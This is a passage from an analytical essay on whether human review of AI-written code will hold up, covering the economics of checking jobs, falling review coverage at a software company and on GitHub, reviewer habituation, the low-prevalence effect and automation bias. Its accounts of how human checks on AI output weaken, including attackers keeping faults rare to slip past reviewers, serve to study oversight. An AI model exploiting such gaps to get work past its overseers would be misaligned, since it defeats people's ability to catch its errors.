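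Catalini and colleagues agree with much of this. They expect firms to keep hiring expert checkers where failure has serious consequences, as in healthcare and defence. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini expects profits to go to companies that understand the risks of AI's output and can take responsibility for them. The two sides mostly agree that checking will be scarce and valuable, but disagree about whether anyone will insist on paying for it.

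The O-ring argument works only if the product is worth little without the check. A space shuttle with a bad seal explodes, but software that nobody reviewed usually runs, and the customer often can't tell the difference. Where checking is optional, cheap production can make it more tempting to cut. In the example, checking went from a fifth of the cost of a feature to two-thirds. Halving the time spent on it saves $50 in both cases, which was 10% of the old cost but is a third of the new one. A competitor that skimps on checking could therefore undercut a careful company by a much larger percentage than before.

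Even if checking becomes more valuable, the number of checkers may fall. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats a job as a bundle of tasks and assumes that a worker must be able to do all those that aren't automated. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work demands more skill, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Pay falls if the machine takes over the hard tasks, because more people can then do the job. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. There are now many more drivers, and they earn less.

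Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Their model assumes that demand for an occupation's output grows strongly as it gets cheaper. They concede that the number of accounting clerks might instead have fallen because customers didn't need much more bookkeeping.

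*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes proofreading as an expert task for an editorial assistant and an inexpert one for a professor. Checking code probably works the same way. If AI catches the routine mistakes and leaves people to judge whether a design is safe, there should be fewer reviewers on higher pay. If AI does the difficult analysis and leaves people to confirm it, there could be more reviewers on lower pay. Pay and the number of reviewers both rise when the job gains tasks, for example when companies start asking reviewers to check work that nobody checked before.

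Higher pay can also make checking less worthwhile. A pay rise as large as the accounting clerks' would raise the cost of a $20 check to nearly $28 if it took just as long. A check that saves $30 would then be barely worth doing.

### Microsoft's testers

In July 2014 Microsoft announced that it would cut up to 18,000 jobs. About 12,500 of them were in the Nokia phone business it had just bought, but the cuts also included software testers. Microsoft merged many of the remaining testing jobs into a general engineering role. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that newer ways of building software often made it sensible for developers to test and fix their own code.

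Microsoft cut its separate testers just after a financial year in which it made a profit of about $22 billion, so a company can cut separate checkers even when its income has not collapsed. The newspaper record could not show this. AI played no part in Microsoft's cuts. The company was moving towards online services that it updated frequently, which made a separate testing stage less useful. Waiting for another team delayed each release, and many escaped errors did less damage than they would have in a program sold on a disc, because engineers could repair an online service within hours.

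The simple rule needs one change to cover this case. Microsoft was choosing between testers and developers who check their own work, so what mattered was how much more the testers would find:

probability of an error × extra detection × loss the producer bears > extra cost

Suppose a developer who rechecks her own code finds 25% of errors at a cost of $4 per change, while a separate tester finds 60% at a cost of $20. If 5% of changes contain an error and each missed error costs $1,000, the tester's extra finds save $17.50 per change for an extra $16, so the tester is just barely worth keeping. If only 2% of changes contain an error, the extra finds save $7, and the company cuts the tester's job. The developer's own check is still worth doing because it saves $5 and costs $4, so every change is still checked, but less thoroughly.

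Supporters of the scarce-complement argument could say that this fits their view too, since frequent releases did increase the need for testing, which developers and automated tests met. That seems right, but it means the argument can be correct that checking work will grow and still be wrong that separate checkers will do it. Testing did survive as a separate occupation, though. Gans describes the same choice between combined and separate roles in hospitals. If AI reads the scans, a hospital might combine the radiologist's remaining work with supervising the AI, or it might create a separate specialist post for supervision.

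In October 2018, Microsoft paused a major Windows update after it deleted some users' files. A few people in the company's public preview programme had reported the problem before the release, but Microsoft missed their reports. Microsoft put the number of cases at about one in 10,000 installations. Nobody can say whether the old testers would have caught the fault, and Windows had serious bugs when they were there, so the episode doesn't show that more errors got through without them. It does show that the loss fell mainly on users, who lost their files, while Microsoft had a delay and some embarrassment.

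### Financial audit

Since the 1930s, US law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have independent accountants examine their accounts. Without this requirement, managers would have little reason to pay for an audit. Investors and lenders bear much of the loss if the accounts are wrong, and managers who have exaggerated their profits would prefer not to be audited. The law gives companies a reason to pay because they can't sell shares to the public without an audit, and losing that ability would cost them far more than the audit does.

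A checking role can survive without a legal requirement if the people who would bear the loss from a missed problem can refuse to deal with companies that skip the check. Many large American companies paid for audits before Congress required them, because investors and banks wanted them. Britain has exempted a growing number of small companies from compulsory audits since 1994, and many of them go without, but others still pay for an audit because a lender asks for one.

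Audit also fits the scarce-complement argument better than testing does. Computers have made it much cheaper to keep accounts, but companies still need auditors because outside investors have little use for unaudited accounts. Autor and Thompson's figures for accounting clerks can't confirm this, because those clerks mostly keep the records that auditors examine.

A law that requires a check is much better at keeping the check in place than at keeping it thorough. Auditors test only a sample of transactions. The company they are checking pays their fee and may prefer a cheap audit to a thorough one. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board in 2002 to inspect auditors' work. Its inspectors have regularly found audits in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support the opinion.

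The requirement also does not protect everyone who does the checking. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that rules which keep a job's tasks together can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job below it. An audit firm, for example, could keep the partner who signs the opinion but lose the junior staff who compare invoices with payments.

Testing and audit differ in more than the law. Testers at Microsoft were employees, while auditors work for outside firms. An engineer can also fix faulty software more easily than a company can repay people who invested based on false accounts. Two cases are too few to separate these influences, though all of them favour the outcome the rule predicts.

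### What keeps a checking job in place

Whether an organisation keeps a separate checking job depends most on who bears the loss from faults. A software supplier has a reason to pay for checks if it has to compensate customers for faults, or if customers would notice a fault and leave. It has little reason to if the harm is spread thinly over people who never learn its source. So the same company might keep testers for its payment system and drop them for a free app.

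The checker also has to find errors that the maker and the automated tests miss. As AI's error rate falls, the same salary is worth paying only if each remaining error is more expensive or the checker is much better at finding it. This favours specialists who check the riskiest part of the work over people who read everything. It also favours checks whose cost doesn't grow with every new item, such as a shared set of tests or an annual audit.

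If these grounds don't justify a separate checker's job, it can still survive because an outsider, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, refuses to accept unchecked work. This only works if the outsider can tell whether the check took place, and it is harder to tell whether the check was careful.

Only some of the causes of the newsroom decline therefore apply to AI oversight. The collapse in advertising doesn't apply, but newspapers also let stories go online unedited because editing delayed them. A software team faces the same pressure when its AI finishes a change in minutes and the reviewer gets to it the next day. In both cases, some of the harm from mistakes falls on readers or users. AI's work may also become reliable enough that most individual checks are no longer worth doing, a reason for cutting checkers that newspapers never had. A company could then cut its checkers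 while its sales grew and its error rate fell, and still release more errors in total than before.

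## How much AI-written code people still review

Code review offers the most detailed evidence on whether software is changing as newsrooms did. Sites such as GitHub record who commented on and approved each change, so researchers can count the human checks on individual changes, which they couldn't do with the newspaper census.

Most code reviewers are developers who also write code, so, unlike a newspaper with a copy desk, a company rarely has a separate review desk to close. Human review can still decline if these developers read a smaller share of the changes or read them less closely. The closest newsroom parallel is therefore the online stories that papers published unedited, rather than the closing of the Dallas copy desk.

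### What reviewers caught before AI agents

How much a decline in review matters depends on what review used to achieve. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. The programmers' most common main reason for reviewing was to find defects, which 44% ranked first. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused code. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logic errors, mostly small ones, and five were about security.

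These figures probably understate what reviewers found. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so their count omits bugs that a reviewer pointed out in one comment and the author fixed without replying. A single comment can also prevent an expensive failure. Still, many of the developers they interviewed complained that reviewers criticized formatting and missed serious problems.

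The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said people who knew the files gave different feedback, which was usually deeper. Reviewers who got stuck often asked the author in person. That may work less well with AI-generated code, since a developer who accepted the code without understanding it can't explain much.

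In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested whether review was linked to escaped errors. They studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which are toolkits for 3D graphics and image analysis. For each software component, they compared the share of changes reviewed with the number of defects fixed in the six months after release. They allowed for other influences, such as the component's size, earlier defects and number of occasional contributors.

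Review coverage helped to explain the number of defects in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, for instance, 87% of the components that turned out to have defects had full coverage, meaning that somebody had reviewed every change to them, compared with 90% of all components. Full coverage was therefore a very weak sign that a component was sound.

Comments were a better guide to defects. Among fully covered components, those where more changes went through without any comment from a teammate had more defects in all three releases that McIntosh and colleagues could test. VTK had too few fully covered components to include. McIntosh's later extension, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, found that the reviewer's expertise was also linked to defects.

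The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The 2014 paper's most striking estimate, of up to five additional defects in a component, comes from a single release and components where authors had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves. The method also rounds any fraction of a predicted defect up to a whole one. A lack of discussion may also be a sign of neglect more than a cause of defects. Several Qt components with little discussion existed only to support an older version of the software, and the team may have lost interest in them.

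Review comments are worth tracking as well as coverage. A company that loses many silent approvals may not lose much checking, but a fall in commented reviews is more worrying.

### A company that tripled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged per developer within twelve months, with the help of AI. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much developers used them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

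He and colleagues estimated how much AI raised output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person started using AI, then subtracting the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Because developers started at different times, this "staggered difference-in-differences" design can separate the effect of using AI from anything that affected the whole company at once. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and can't say how much of the rest came from AI.

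The design doesn't work for measuring AI's effect on review, because AI reviewers reached every developer at about the same time. The review figures therefore only compare one company before and after that change, and something other than AI could have contributed to the difference.

By the end of the period the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with a review by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

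These percentages hide how much reviewing people still did, because they apply to a much larger total. The table below shows what happened for every 100 pull requests that developers opened at the start:

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× |
| Any human review | 89 | 211 | 2.4× |
| – with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| – silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9× |
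| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9× |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before and commented on more of them, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. These figures are approximate because the published shares are rounded and may not cover exactly the same months as the growth in volume.

Of the 210 extra pull requests in the table, about 122 got a human review and only 26 got a human comment. To keep coverage at 89%, each reviewer would have needed to review about twice as many pull requests as before. On average, they reviewed about 1.6 times as many, mostly by approving more of them without comment.

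AI tools reviewed 84% of the 310 pull requests, which leaves about 50 without an AI review. So up to about half of the 99 pull requests without a human reviewer may have had no review at all, and AI tools reviewed the rest. How well an AI review replaces a human one depends on how many errors it finds.

Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less attention than other code. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month. They also adjusted for size because larger changes attract more attention from reviewers, for which they cite a 2018 case study of code review at Google by Sadowski and colleagues. After the target was set, AI-labelled pull requests were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. So human review coverage fell for the company's code in general. A developer who still wrote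 everything by hand would have been competing for the same reviewers' time.

### Why changes skipped the queue

Review delays help explain why the company let so many changes through without human review. Many published figures on these delays come from firms that sell tools to shorten them, so independent measurements are useful. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to a decision.

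Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a human review with comments took more than about 63 hours from the start of work to the merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. The company got faster overall because fewer changes went through human review with comments, which was slower. Towards the end of the period, it also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

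The software company still had an automated check, unlike the newspapers that put stories online unedited to save time. But its target also discouraged review. The company counted merged pull requests and set no goal for how many should get human review, and most reviewers had their own pull requests to finish.

Keeping up human review is probably harder at this company than at most. He and colleagues regard it as close to ideal for raising output with AI, because it has unlimited access to AI tools, many new repositories and strong pressure from management. A company whose output grows by only a third may never have to choose between waiting for reviewers and doing without them.

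### What flat revert rates can show

If fewer human reviews had let many more bad changes through, one might expect more reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, usually because the earlier ones broke something. At this company, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the beginning, and developers' own share of reverts didn't rise after they started using AI.

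That is decent evidence against large numbers of obvious failures. When a change stops customers from logging in, somebody notices within hours and undoes it, no matter how busy the reviewers are.

With three times as many pull requests, the company must have had well over twice as many reverts if the share of pull requests reverted stayed flat or fell only slightly.

The share would also barely move if review lost some of its value. Suppose human review used to catch one fault serious enough to require a revert in every 100 changes it covered. Removing it from another 21% of changes would then add about one revert per 500 pull requests. That rise would be hard to see in monthly data, particularly if AI reviewers caught some of the same faults.

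Many escaped errors never lead to a revert. Developers often fix a bug with a new change and leave the original in place. A revert also depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Code that is merely hard to maintain never triggers a revert.

He and colleagues therefore also looked for follow-up fixes. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect more activity in general rather than more cleaning up. The measure is very coarse, though. Authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of about 45% of all changes, and most of those fixes were presumably unrelated to the change.

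*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used a stricter test and found a less reassuring result. It studied merged pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests that identifies those opened by AI agents. A later change counted as a fix only if it merged within 30 days, edited at least one of the same files and repaired something the original change had introduced. An AI model judged nearly all the pairs of original and later changes, and agreed with a human annotator about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

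By this test, 3.7% of the agents' merged changes needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Revert rates would miss most of this difference, because the fixes were usually new changes. The company's follow-up measure could easily miss it too, because the gap is only 1.3 percentage points and the reported significance level suggests a margin of error of about two points either way on the company's comparison.

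The two results may also differ because the settings do. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied changes from the first half of 2025, when agents were weaker, and an agent that opens its own pull request may get less supervision than a developer using AI at work. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent, so some of those fixes may be later steps of a single job that the agent did in pieces. The comparison does show that reverts can stay flat even when the rate of escaped errors is noticeably higher.

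### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* also uses data from AIDev. Of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents opened in fairly popular repositories, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and 16% showed some sign of a human reviewer.

It would be easy to conclude that people wave AI code through. But the researchers also compared agents' and people's pull requests in repositories that had both, and there the difference almost disappears:

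| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI review only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Any human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these shared repositories, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to get some review, and about equally likely to get a human review. The 61% must therefore come mainly from the other repositories. Excluding the shared repositories leaves 23,980 agent pull requests. About 74% of these had no recorded review, and only about 10% had a human reviewer.

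The data don't show why review is so rare there. Some of these projects may have a single developer who tells an agent what to do, looks over the result and merges it. Nobody else would be around to review the code even if the developer had written it by hand, so this explanation has little to do with AI weakening review. In other projects, agents may produce more code than the maintainers can keep up with, which is what premise 3 predicts.

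The other surprise in the table is that more than a third of people's pull requests had only an AI reviewer. So human review isn't necessarily healthy just because people treat both kinds of code alike. Human review of both could have declined together, as it did at the company, and a single snapshot can't show whether it had.

Having "any human reviewer" also doesn't mean that a person read the code carefully. In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the code carefully or may only have seen the test fail. The remaining human comments include thanks and brief approvals.

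The researchers also made an error in the opposite direction by counting every pull request without comments as unreviewed, which would include silent approvals. Their 30% is therefore closer in meaning to the company's 21% with a human comment than to its 68% with any human review. The same method would have counted about half of the company's pull requests as unreviewed even though a human had approved them.

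Estimates of how much AI-written code people review can vary widely with the definition of review, even within the same dataset. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, describe 89% of closed agent pull requests from AIDev (9,799 of 11,048) as human-reviewed. That figure excludes pull requests where only bots commented but seems to include those with no comments at all. When they read 364 of the merged ones closely, they found that reviewers had given feedback or added their own corrections in only 15%, and they saw neither in 79%.

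Other researchers also sometimes misreport a figure when they cite it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite the 61% as the share of agent pull requests without recorded human review, but it is the share with no recorded review by either a human or an AI. The share without recorded human review is 84%.

### AI research projects

The code most relevant to AI oversight is the code that AI developers use. Bodkin and colleagues collected pull requests from 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its opening, even if that person approved it without comment.

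Human coverage, summed from Bodkin and colleagues' monthly figures, fell from about 76% at the start of 2024 to 69% in the second quarter of 2026. Nearly all of this fall comes from 42 accounts that they call "fleet operators". Each of these merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which suggests heavy automation. Their share of merged pull requests rose from 5% to 15%, while human coverage of their work fell from 49% to 22%. Coverage for all other accounts was 77% in both periods.

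Some of the fall also reflects changes in which projects were active. In the 332 repositories that were in use throughout, overall coverage rose slightly, from about 76% to 78%, and coverage of the fleet operators' work barely fell. So the decline came from high-volume accounts in projects that joined later or were less active.

Pull requests with traces of AI use had lower coverage than others, typically by eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with many contributors than to those with many pull requests. As on GitHub more widely, the project a change belongs to seems to matter more than whether AI wrote it. The comparison is weak because it relies on AI tools leaving a mark. Only 17% of pull requests had one by mid-2026, and many of the others must contain AI-written code too.

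The decline in review comments is more concerning. Excluding the fleet operators, reviewers made about four comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.8 for changes without traces of AI and 1.4 for changes with them. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Comments per line fell partly because the changes got bigger. Judging by the monthly figures, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines to about 630. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by roughly a fifth, from about 1.45 to 1.14, which is much less than the fall per line. Whether the larger changes needed more comments depends on what was in them. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers can reasonably skip, and new logic that somebody ought to read.

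All of this concerns public code, and the leading AI companies may treat their internal code differently. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also quote Anthropic as predicting that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep pace with its model. We can't tell from a personal remark and a forecast what share of either company's code people review.

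### Where coverage held up

The established AI projects and the software company both started with most changes getting a human review, but only the company saw a large fall:

| | Software company | 332 established AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting period | Early 2025 | Early 2024 |
| End of period | April 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Growth in pull requests | 3.1× | 1.5× |
| Any human review at the start | 89% | 76% |
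| Any human review at the end | 68% | 78% |

The obvious difference is that the company's output grew faster. The AI projects had about one and a half times as many merged pull requests as before, and the company's pool of reviewers grew by about that much too. If the company's output had grown at the same rate, it could have kept coverage steady without asking anyone to review more. The AI projects haven't yet faced the same pressure, so their steady coverage is only limited evidence that human review can keep up with faster growth.

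Open-source projects can also leave changes unmerged, an option the company had largely given up by setting its target. Across all the AI repositories in the study, the share of pull requests that projects merged within eight weeks fell from 75% in early 2024 to 72% in late 2025, then to 64% and 57% in the first two quarters of 2026. The company's merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%.

Coverage in the AI projects counts only merged changes, so a maintainer can keep it high by leaving the rest unmerged. Some of the unmerged changes were presumably duplicates or poor work, and part of the fall may come from newer projects with different habits. Still, the fall suggests that when people can't check everything, a project can keep up its checks by accepting fewer changes. Newspapers with shrinking copy desks could have done the same by publishing fewer stories, but most were trying to publish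 more.

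## Whether the remaining reviewers still find errors

Coverage held up in the established AI projects, but reviewers there may be catching fewer errors because they read less closely or know less about the code. To find out, researchers have to follow the same reviewers over time or give them work with errors the researchers already know about.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025, left by 400 people in the AIDev collection who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. From the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

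The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes seven percentage points less often than people's changes in the same repositories. By June they approved them ten points more often, partly because approvals of people's code had fallen from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers weren't just getting more lenient about everything. The comparison is weaker if developers had started giving the simple jobs to agents, because the changes they still wrote themselves would have been harder and reviewers would have had more reason to hold them up.

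Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have stopped looking closely after many good experiences (habituation). They may have been right to trust the agents more, because the agents' code may have improved. Or they may have had too much to review, which would fit the rise in the median wait for a review from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a rank correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have inspected the code as closely as before.

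But the number of comments depends on how many faults a reviewer finds as well as how hard she looks. Someone who reads better code just as carefully will have less to say about it. The two measures also aren't independent. About 60% of the earliest reviews consisted only of comments, neither approving the change nor requesting changes. When an approval replaces one of these, approvals go up and comments usually go down, whatever the reviewer's reason.

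Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did. The two effects are hard to separate, however, because experience and date both only increase for any one reviewer, and the typical reviewer had just 17 reviews to analyse.

Better data could tell the explanations apart. Researchers could plant known errors in some changes, or count the errors that escape from approved ones:

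| Explanation | Share of planted errors caught | Escaped errors per approved change | When reviewers have less to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Falls with experience | Rises | Little changes |
| Justified trust | Steady, or falls somewhat | Steady or falls | Little changes |
| Workload | Falls in busy weeks | Rises in busy weeks | Reviewers catch more again |

Having new and experienced reviewers judge the same changes in the same month would also help show whether the code had improved. If it had, both groups should approve the changes at about the same rate.

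Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, so they can't rule out that reviewers' trust in the agents was justified. Their data also end in July 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now. Reviewers have since had more reason to trust agents and more opportunity to get used to them.

### Faults that pass the tests

Experimenters can remove doubt about the code's quality by planting faults in it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a fault the checks missed in the other two. The experimenters had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

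Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

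A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after one with failing checks. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A third of the tasks contained a hidden fault. Reviewers at work probably see serious faults much less often, which could make them worse at spotting those faults.

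### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that made it well known, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

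When targets are rare, people don't seem to lose the ability to recognise them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a rare target (a shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity, or how well they could tell targets from everything else, didn't reliably change. The smaller studies reported the biggest shifts, which suggests that journals may have published striking results more readily, so the true average shift is probably smaller.

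Suppose, for example, that an airport screener stops every bag that looks suspicious enough, and that at her current threshold she misses about 7% of weapons and stops about 7% of harmless bags. If ten bags in 1,000 contain a weapon, she will find nine of them but also stop more than 60 harmless bags. She can raise her threshold until she stops only about seven harmless bags, but then she misses three of the ten weapons, even though she can tell weapons from harmless items as well as before. (These numbers assume that suspicion follows two bell curves, one for harmless bags and one for weapons, with centres three standard deviations apart.)

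Raising the threshold for querying a change can be sensible. A code reviewer who queries dozens of sound changes to find one more bug wastes a lot of her colleagues' time. But if that bug would let an attacker into the payment system, she should probably query them anyway.

Reviewers can also let an error through because their minds have wandered, without weighing the evidence. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

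### What rarer errors do to detection

Better AI makes fewer errors, so a reviewer may catch a smaller share of them, but the number that escape can still fall. At Wolfe's rates, people checking 1,000 items would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare. The miss rate quadruples, but the number of misses falls by more than 90%. Output would have to grow almost twelvefold for misses to return to 35.

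Human checking is less worthwhile when errors are rare, because there are fewer errors to find and reviewers find a smaller share of them. In the earlier example, a check that found 60% of errors saved the company $12 once AI had cut the error rate to 2%. If reviewers then caught only 40% of errors, the same check would save $8.

The effect is most dangerous where the rare errors are the worst ones, or where somebody causes them deliberately. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants a simulated office job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because software that filters out most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. They add that an attacker could exploit this by keeping attacks rare.

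This experiment is closer to code review than a search for weapons in X-ray images is, because participants had to read. But at the 1% rate each participant saw only about three attacks, and deciding whether an email is suspicious is much quicker than working out what a large code change does.

Professional experience doesn't seem to protect much against the low-prevalence effect. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer abnormalities, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

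The effect may well be smaller in code review. In many experiments, people learn after each answer whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback makes the effect larger. But reviewers may not learn for months that they missed something. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect even reverses, and people start counting milder cases as targets. A reviewer who rarely sees a real bug might begin to treat matters of taste as bugs.

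A screener also knows roughly what a weapon looks like, but a code reviewer has to work out what the program should do before she can spot a fault. Even when faults are common, she may miss one because she doesn't understand the code.

Most of the experiments used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, a range that includes the 3.7% of agents' merged changes on GitHub that later needed a fix. So it seems likely that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors get rarer, but it isn't safe to assume that their misses would quadruple. Giving reviewers the same faulty changes mixed with either many or few sound ones would measure the effect directly.

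Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in one experiment where targets made up 10% of the items. Each person was already missing more than half of the targets, so the majority outvoted those who had seen them. When one objection is enough to stop a change, as it often is in code review, two reviewers who each miss 60% of errors would together miss 36%, provided they don't tend to overlook the same ones.

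### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can occur only after a machine has offered an answer, whereas the low-prevalence effect can occur without a machine.

A clear example comes from the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Here is how often the radiologists gave the right rating:

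| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was incorrect. They were rating images in an experiment, and the suggestions didn't come from a real system, so the figures don't measure the error rate in ordinary clinics.

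Doctors in another experiment caught only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The doctors might have missed just as many in a colleague's draft, so this result alone isn't evidence of automation bias.

Results from real clinics are more encouraging. In the randomised trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers couldn't reliably tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the AI's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

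Some people distrust AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. AI had written all the fixes, but after each choice the experimenters falsely said that a human had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted their bias.

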